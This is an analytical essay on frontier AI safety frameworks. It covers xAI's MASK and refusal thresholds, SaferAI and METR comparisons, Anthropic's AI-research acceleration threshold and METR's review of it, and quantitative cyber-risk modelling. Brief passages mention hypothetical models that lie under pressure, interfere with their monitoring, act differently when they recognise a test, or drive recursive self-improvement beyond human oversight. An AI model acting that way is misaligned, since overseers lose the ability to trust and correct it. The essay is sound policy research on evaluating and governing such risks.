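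When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI makes a similar allowance but promises to announce publicly when it adjusts its safeguards for this reason. Google DeepMind's framework includes no such promise.

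The reply is right about what one company can achieve alone. It is weaker when a company's model is better than its rivals', and release 4 adds more attacks than any earlier release. Even an equally capable model can add some risk, because if one company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can move to another. And if every company only matched the weakest safeguards on any available model, none would have a reason to improve its own.

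It therefore makes sense to use the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk has crossed a threshold, and the current one to judge how much a particular safeguard would help. Google DeepMind does roughly this. For its Critical Capability Levels, it compares a model with a world without generative AI, and it considers rival models only afterwards, when it assesses the remaining risk. A model that has reached one of these levels still needs a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

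### xAI's numbers and what they measured

xAI started with numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, suggested a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, "e.g. 15%", and listed the average expert virologist's score as 22.1%. The draft left the final figure for later. The latest models score far above the experts, so a limit of 15% would by now have caught all of them.

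xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, used two other measures instead, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated them in December. To release a model, xAI required:

- a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie;
- an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio.

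These limits are much easier to apply than "sufficient uplift". MASK is public, so an outsider with access to a Grok model could run it and compare the result with the limit. The restricted questions are internal to xAI, so outsiders have to trust the company's figure.

But even a precise test is valid for a threshold only if its score tracks the danger the threshold is meant to catch. xAI used MASK to limit the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", where misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

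That may go slightly too far, because a dishonest model would probably be harder to supervise. But xAI did not explain how a MASK score relates to the chance of losing control, or why the limit should be half. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and so would one that almost never lied on MASK but interfered with its monitoring on the rare occasions when this mattered. Another model might fail only because it repeats a misleading sales pitch when instructed to, which is bad behaviour but doesn't suggest that it could escape anyone's control.

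Meta also uses MASK, and gives a score of at least 40% as an example limit for models that have reached certain abilities. If this means the model must be honest at least 40% of the time, a model honest 45% of the time and dishonest 55% would pass at Meta and fail at xAI. Both limits are exact, but neither company explains how it chose its number.

The limit on restricted questions has a different problem, because it measures safeguards rather than capability. A weak model that gave useless answers to 10% of the questions would fail, while a very capable one that gave excellent answers to 4% would pass. Attackers can also reword a question and try again. If each version had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tried 50 would have an 87% chance. Real attempts aren't independent and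 xAI might notice the pattern, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Refusal rates help show whether safeguards work, but not whether a model is capable enough to need them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to get round its safeguards. That is reassuring about the chat product, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. xAI's December framework listed four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, but set no score limit for any of them.

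Even a valid test becomes less useful over time. One reason is saturation, when nearly all new models score close to the maximum or well past the limit. The test then can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Meta's 75% line will eventually have this problem, because every strong model will pass the simple challenges and the decision will depend on the harder ones.

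Another reason is training to the test, where a developer deliberately or accidentally trains a model on material that closely resembles the test questions. On a capability test, this can make the model look more capable than it is and cause a false alarm. On a test of honesty or refusals, it can make the model look safer than it is. Meta tries to prevent this by keeping certain safety tests away from the teams that train its models. xAI acknowledged the related problem that a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test.

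xAI's treatment of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, shows how much the exact numbers mattered in practice. In the model card, xAI argued that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit applied to every release and had no exception for programming models. It added that xAI had not reported whether the model met the limit on restricted questions. The precise wording made it possible for an outsider to notice the exception, but it did not stop xAI from making one. A still sharper definition wouldn't have changed that.

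xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, drops the earlier numerical limits and names no benchmarks. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" without specifying either, and bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also accepts that frontier models with the right tools can already provide "meaningful uplift" in cyberattacks. Microsoft defines a threshold in almost the same words, but xAI does not attach one to them.

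xAI did little direct harm to safety by dropping its old limits, since meeting them was weak evidence that a model was safe. But it could have replaced them with better ones. Outsiders now have no published limit to compare a Grok model with, so they could not catch an exception like the one for Grok Code Fast 1.

### How the frameworks compare across the industry

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise their decisions. For each framework and criterion, the raters published a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

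Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, with 75% for governance and 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that companies find governance easier than measuring risk.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, or how much risk it is willing to accept. The raters criticized the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's 2026 thresholds still depend on both words.

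These scores are good evidence that the frameworks lack things other industries consider normal, but weaker evidence of how safely each company behaves. SaferAI rated written commitments, and it acknowledges that its scoring involved subjective judgement and that companies' practice may differ. Simeon Campos, who criticized the 2023 policies for leaving out risk limits, co-wrote the report, and its criteria follow an approach he helped develop. Someone who thinks AI is too new for the standards of nuclear engineering would give the low scores less weight, and SaferAI itself says they may be natural in such a young field.

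METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what twelve companies' policies contain, without scoring them. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine specified how often to test, and all twelve had some way of holding people accountable. These counts don't distinguish vague thresholds from testable ones, so most companies could have thresholds and still get low marks from SaferAI.

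Both comparisons used versions of the frameworks from before the 2026 revisions. SaferAI had complained that some companies weakened their commitments without a change log or a justification, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a reasonable update from a retreat. Meta now publishes a change log that lists its new standard and the milder responses to it. xAI gives no reason for removing its limits.

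## Anthropic's threshold for accelerated AI research

xAI dropped its numbers in 2026, but Anthropic kept one at the centre of its threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D). Anthropic reaches that threshold if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and AI itself is a substantial cause. In August 2026 it reported that it had not got there, and in November it announced that it had. Much of the argument in between was about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.

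The threshold addresses the concern that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then speed up the work further, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each new model would arrive sooner, leaving less time to check whether the last one was safe. This could go wrong even if nobody misused a model, so the threshold doesn't depend on an attacker or a weapon. It also describes the pace of a company's work, whereas the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe what a single model can do.

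### From "dramatic acceleration" to a doubling

The October 2024 policy had one threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning faster growth in effective compute. In March 2025, Anthropic split these conditions into separate levels and added detail about the safeguards for each.

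The policy defined "dramatic" quantitatively. The effective compute of the world's best model had to grow as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold per year. Two years of growth at that pace is 35 × 35, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

Version 3.0 (February 2026) instead referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either the overall improvement in AI capabilities or the output of researchers. Anthropic specified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant aggregate capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and said this did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

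Under the wording in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if a model can replace the research staff, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress with AI as a substantial cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline as the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much to AI research. By her account, it must also be plausible that the speed-up came from automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

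| Policy | What has to double | Earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Growth in the effective compute of the world's best model | Average of 2018–2024 |
| Version 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress", with two possible meanings | 2018–2024 |
| Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | No change of substance |
| July 2026 | Progress in overall capabilities, observed or expected, with AI a substantial cause (or a model can replace the research staff) | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

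The July baseline is stricter in one way, because the fastest pace in a period can't be lower than the average for that period. Counting expected progress, however, makes the threshold easier to meet. The 2024 definition had also allowed for projected growth, but the allowance mattered a great deal in November.

### What Anthropic's employees thought

Anthropic's first difficult decision was whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its automated research tests, so it relied mainly on a staff survey, reported in the model's system card. It asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. None of them thought so, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

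Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, none out of 16 would be consistent with about 17% of its staff holding the opposite view. And if a few of the best-informed researchers had disagreed with everyone else, it's not obvious that Anthropic should have gone with the majority.

In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. It added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating any of it.

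METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, but its survey was weak evidence for it.

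A sharper definition might not have changed Anthropic's response. Once a model crossed this threshold, the policy required a written case about the risks of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

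Other surveys asked how much more productive AI made people. In the forum post *wunan's shortform*, wunan discusses a system card that reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users of the model. wunan argues that people tend to overestimate these gains, and that if the figures were accurate, even the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress had been too slow. A wider survey by METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and its speed by 3 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt figures that large.

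Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized the company for not explaining how such a figure relates to a doubling of overall progress. It asked whether Anthropic meant that progress might double once the survey result reached about 40x. Using a survey that mostly captures impressions in this way would be legitimate, but only if Anthropic published the reasoning behind the conversion.

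### How much faster researchers have to work

Cotra, who works at METR, has published one such conversion, based on the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose better methods and more compute each contribute one unit of growth per year. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires methods to contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

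Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing. With the same computing, an improvement in methods of 2 to 3 times therefore needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep providing more help to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough guess is that doubling the pace of progress now requires researchers to work about 10 times as fast.

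This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If output rose with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling output would take about 4.8 times the labour instead of nine. But under most reasonable assumptions, researchers have to speed up much more than overall progress does, which is why the April clarification was important.

Under the other meaning of "progress", Anthropic might have reached the threshold by the spring of 2026. In the second quarter, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Whatever the right figure was, two careful readers of version 3.0 could have disagreed about whether Anthropic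 had reached the threshold.

### The August report and its private version

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was its first to use the July wording. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged. AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it had doubled the speed.

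Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

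METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers leaned against this. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

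METR is right that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a judgment reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2 and that the company itself thought it might have passed the threshold. The gap between the estimate and the threshold is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of AI progress.

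The August wording also deals only with the pace Anthropic had already reached, whereas the July threshold counted an expected doubling too. The central estimate was just below two and models were still improving quickly, so Anthropic would have needed a reason to think that the pace was about to level off. Its view that the estimate was probably too high partly answers this, since a true figure of 1.6 would have been further below two.

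### METR's wider assessment

METR's second document was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

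The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence outside the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

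They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it had lasted so long.

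Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and was not yet making fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this could change soon. This suggests that Anthropic had not met the threshold in the other way, by having a model that could replace its research staff.

The staff surveys pointed to a larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra noted that this is close to the 10 times in her calculation. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figures came from informal Slack polls, and that METR considered them very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and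 an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

### How the ratio changes with the method

Testing the threshold means dividing the current pace by an earlier one, and both numbers depend on choices. The table starts with estimates from Anthropic and METR. The last three rows are calculations from METR's figure of 1.9, and the first of these also uses an invented figure for the fastest earlier pace.

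| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, without those models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with every developer's models included | 1.4 |
| METR's full range across alternative methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate, if the fastest earlier pace was 20% above the average | 1.6 |
| AI's contribution alone, if it caused 80% of the speed-up | 1.7 |
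| Current pace against the pace without AI's contribution | 1.6 |

#### Which earlier pace

METR compared the past year with an earlier average, but the July wording uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much as the baseline. Suppose Anthropic's average was 10 index points per year and its fastest sustained pace was 12. A current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but about 1.6 times the fastest pace. To reach the threshold, Anthropic would need 24 points per year, which is twice the fastest pace and 2.4 times the average.

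The acceleration of late 2025 makes the baseline harder to choose. If the acceleration had mostly non-AI causes and lasted long enough to count as "sustained", the faster pace could become the baseline, and the ratio would be much lower. If AI was already contributing a good deal by then, the baseline has to come from an earlier and probably slower period.

METR also warned that Anthropic's early pace may have been unusually low, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would count against a doubling, while the second suggests that the figures for Anthropic alone are the better guide.

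#### Which models

An outsider with access only to Anthropic's released models would find less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from those models that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That argument is hard to defend given the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and adding the newest data raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

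Anthropic's estimates had been rising before METR finished. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. The estimates went from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 in six weeks, but they did not all use the same data, so the pace may not have risen by that much. A company's answer can depend heavily on when it last updated the chart.

#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A ratio of 1.9 means that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72 and other causes added 0.18, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If the threshold had required AI to double progress by itself, the total would have had to reach 2.25, because 80% of the 1.25 increase is 1.

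The statement that Benzinga reported in August instead compares the pace of the work with what it would be without AI. On the figures above, the pace without AI would be 1.18, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18). But if ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed. If its pace would have fallen to 0.9, AI has made progress about 2.1 times as fast. A company can therefore be above two on this comparison and below two on the one in its policy.

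#### Observed or expected progress

A one-year average can also understate the current pace. Suppose progress rose steadily from 1.5 times the old pace in October 2025 to 2.3 times in October 2026. The average would be 1.9, but the pace would have passed 2 in mid-May. METR acknowledged that it might be underestimating the acceleration for this reason, since some growth rates had recently increased again.

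"Expect" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic saw a 60% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup next year and a 40% chance of a 2.7-fold speedup, its average forecast would be 2.1-fold, but it would still think a doubling less likely than not. Whether the threshold is met also depends on whose forecast counts. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

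#### Whether benchmarks measure overall progress

All of these ratios depend on the index measuring the right thing. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's finding covers well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that software or a language model can grade these tasks, and that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Nobody knows whether, on balance, this proxy overstates or understates growth in overall capabilities.

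### The "substantial" in the definition

Anthropic quantifies the speed-up but requires only that AI's contribution to it be "substantial". Suppose two companies both double their pace of progress. AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up at the first and 30% at the second, so without AI they would have reached 1.2 and 1.7 times their old pace, respectively. The first company has clearly met the condition. The second could argue either way, because 30% is substantial by some people's standards, but most of its speed-up came from elsewhere.

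If METR's estimate is roughly right, this vagueness would not have changed the outcome of Anthropic's own case in October 2026, because both 80% and 50% are substantial by any ordinary meaning. It matters more for July, when AI's share may have been well below 80%, since other causes were probably important when the acceleration began and AI's share grew over time.

The standard of proof is also loose, since by Cotra's description the speed-up only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. Once METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute and staff were reporting large gains, it would have been hard to argue that AI was not a plausible cause. A dispute over the threshold would therefore have to be about the ratio and its baseline.

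### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and had to describe its risks to investors. In its prospectus of 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the statement referred to Anthropic's assessment of future models, and that the company had not found any of its current models to be past the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away, and that it might not recognise a future one in time.

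Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. She argued that capabilities had improved about twice as fast as before for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

On observed progress, she is more confident than the evidence allows. If one treats the interval around METR's 1.9 as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2, and using the fastest earlier pace would lower that chance. Her case is much stronger on expected progress. METR had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop further improvement in the next 12 months, and it thought there was a substantial risk that progress would accelerate again. (It was not confident about the bottlenecks, because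 its view of them had changed several times during the assessment.)

Anthropic took roughly this position in its prospectus of 10 November, stating that it had met the threshold based on the progress it expected. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month, concluded that the model itself had not met the threshold.

These two statements can both be true, because a company can expect models it is still developing to double its pace even if its newest public model is not enough to do so. But they show a difficulty in treating a rate of progress as a capability threshold. System cards assess one model at a time, so in July 2026 someone who read only the latest card could easily have missed that the company as a whole was close to the threshold.

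No single new measurement appears to explain the change between August and November. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two in August, and METR's central estimates in November were 1.9 for the index and about 2 overall. The newer models strengthened the case, but the decision depended mainly on whether to count expected progress and how to treat an estimate so close to the threshold.

A clearer rule for uncertain cases could therefore have changed the date. Anthropic said privately in August that it might already exceed a factor of two. Under its 2025 rule for doubtful cases, that statement would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. A more precise number would not have helped, because no available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

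### What the determination changed

Rodriguez says that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A threshold based on expected progress suits this plan because better security takes time to build. It is less useful if Anthropic doesn't recognise that a doubling is expected until the doubling is already under way.

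The wider response included a delayed training run and waiting periods. According to UA.News, Anthropic was also considering policy changes to keep humans in control of frontier model development. The company said it did not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight.

METR's view that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe is a fair defence of the August report. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean disaster is close. If Anthropic was about three months late, the delay may have caused no harm. But an early warning is much less useful if a company waits for its central estimate to pass the limit, especially when the risk grows at the same pace the company is measuring.

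### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both METR documents. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and disclose whether its findings depended on them. In the wider assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

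The redactions hide more about the causes of the acceleration than about its size. Outsiders can see METR's estimate of 1.9, its interval and the results of several other methods. They can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80% share, and thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redacted material is the main evidence for whether AI is a "substantial" cause and whether to expect a doubling, so the vaguest parts of the definition are also the hardest for outsiders to test.

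Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

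That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods. It is a weaker argument for hiding the private August report's statement that Anthropic might already exceed a factor of two, because that statement would not have helped a competitor build anything. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

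## Thresholds expressed as expected harm

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of progress, is numerical but isn't tied to any particular amount of harm. A company could instead decide how much harm it is willing to risk, then work out how capable a model would have to be to cause it. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for numerical risk limits of this kind that outsiders could verify. Such a limit is exact, but no model test measures yearly risk directly, so the company also needs a way to relate test results to the limit.

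### Working back from a limit on harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that companies derive their capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first sets a risk threshold. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The company then studies how the harm could come about and sets its capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that limit. When it tests a new model, it relies mainly on the capability threshold.

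Suppose the limit is an average of one extra death per year. If two groups each attempt a certain kind of attack once a year, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people (all these figures are invented), a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000 without exceeding the limit. Experts would then have to judge which test score corresponds to that increase. If the number of groups rose to 20, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 200,000, and the company would need a lower capability threshold even though its model hadn't changed.

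Measuring expected harm in deaths or dollars lets a company compare risks from different areas. A company that words its biology and cyber thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

Choosing the limit is difficult, though, even with other industries as a guide, because their limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit also depends on how many hazards it covers. US rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, which were later replaced with a single limit of 100 in a million for all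 three combined.

Koessler and colleagues did not want risk thresholds alone to decide releases, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues would therefore treat the estimates as only one consideration, even when setting capability thresholds. A company could keep a threshold that seems too lax given the estimates if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability had large benefits. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives the company a lot of freedom to set the threshold where it wants.

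### Estimating the harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to produce such estimates. Their method, developed at SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a success.
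3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose proxy measures, usually benchmark scores, that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total yearly harm.

In the fifth step, the researchers might ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest one its model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses the answers with the others, and then revises them. In the sixth step, a computer repeatedly picks values from those ranges and calculates the harm each time. The result might be a 90% chance that the expected damage from a model with a given score exceeds $1 billion per year.

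Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one scenario this way, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in the role of cybersecurity experts. The models' estimates closely followed the trend in the estimates of one of two human groups, which is only limited support for using models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, applied the method to a set of cyberattack scenarios. According to Anterola and colleagues, the human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of these scenarios, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses.

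Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Ignoring this link can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 100 attempts with a 1% success rate and 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate are equally likely. The average number of successful attacks is about 50, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives about 30.

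A Bayesian network can represent links like this. Each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows show which quantities influence others, and new evidence about one node changes the estimates for connected nodes. Jackson and colleagues proposed using these networks for cyber thresholds in January 2026. Their case study is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. The study covers how AI affects the messages, the choice of victims, the volume of attacks and the defences.

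Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can raise the share of people who fall for a phishing message from 5% to 10%. They therefore expect 6% of people to fall for it, on average. The model then passes a persuasion test that 90% of models with this ability would pass, along with 30% of less persuasive models. The analysts should now put the chance at 43% and expect about 7.1% of people to fall for the message. The network would use this new figure to update the estimate of stolen money.

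The two methods have a lot in common, since Murray and colleagues also use a simple Bayesian network to combine their estimates. Researchers from both teams compared the methods after a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports still no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The paper takes inspiration from the nuclear risk studies of the 1970s, which Campos had cited as a precedent, but points out that nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system.

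### A formula for cyberattacks

The most ambitious attempt to turn expected harm into thresholds is the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. They wanted minimum thresholds, or floors, that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate:

added harm = *s* × (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The exposure factor *s* equals 1 for ordinary public access to the model, less than 1 if the company restricts access, and more than 1 if it publishes the weights. Adding up the results for every kind of attack gives the total.

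Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts per year without AI, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. With AI they make 1,200 attempts and 15% succeed, for a total of $180 million, so the model has added $80 million in harm. If limiting access to vetted users cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would be $8 million. To keep the added harm below $20 million, the company would have to cut exposure to less than a quarter.

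For the real calculation, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion per year, which comes from a review of 27 earlier estimates. The plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add:

| How the company releases the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
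| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The limit is $1 billion, a figure taken from California law. That is about 1.5% of the $67.9 billion in expected harm under public access, so a company would have to reduce exposure to that share of what public access allows.

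### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

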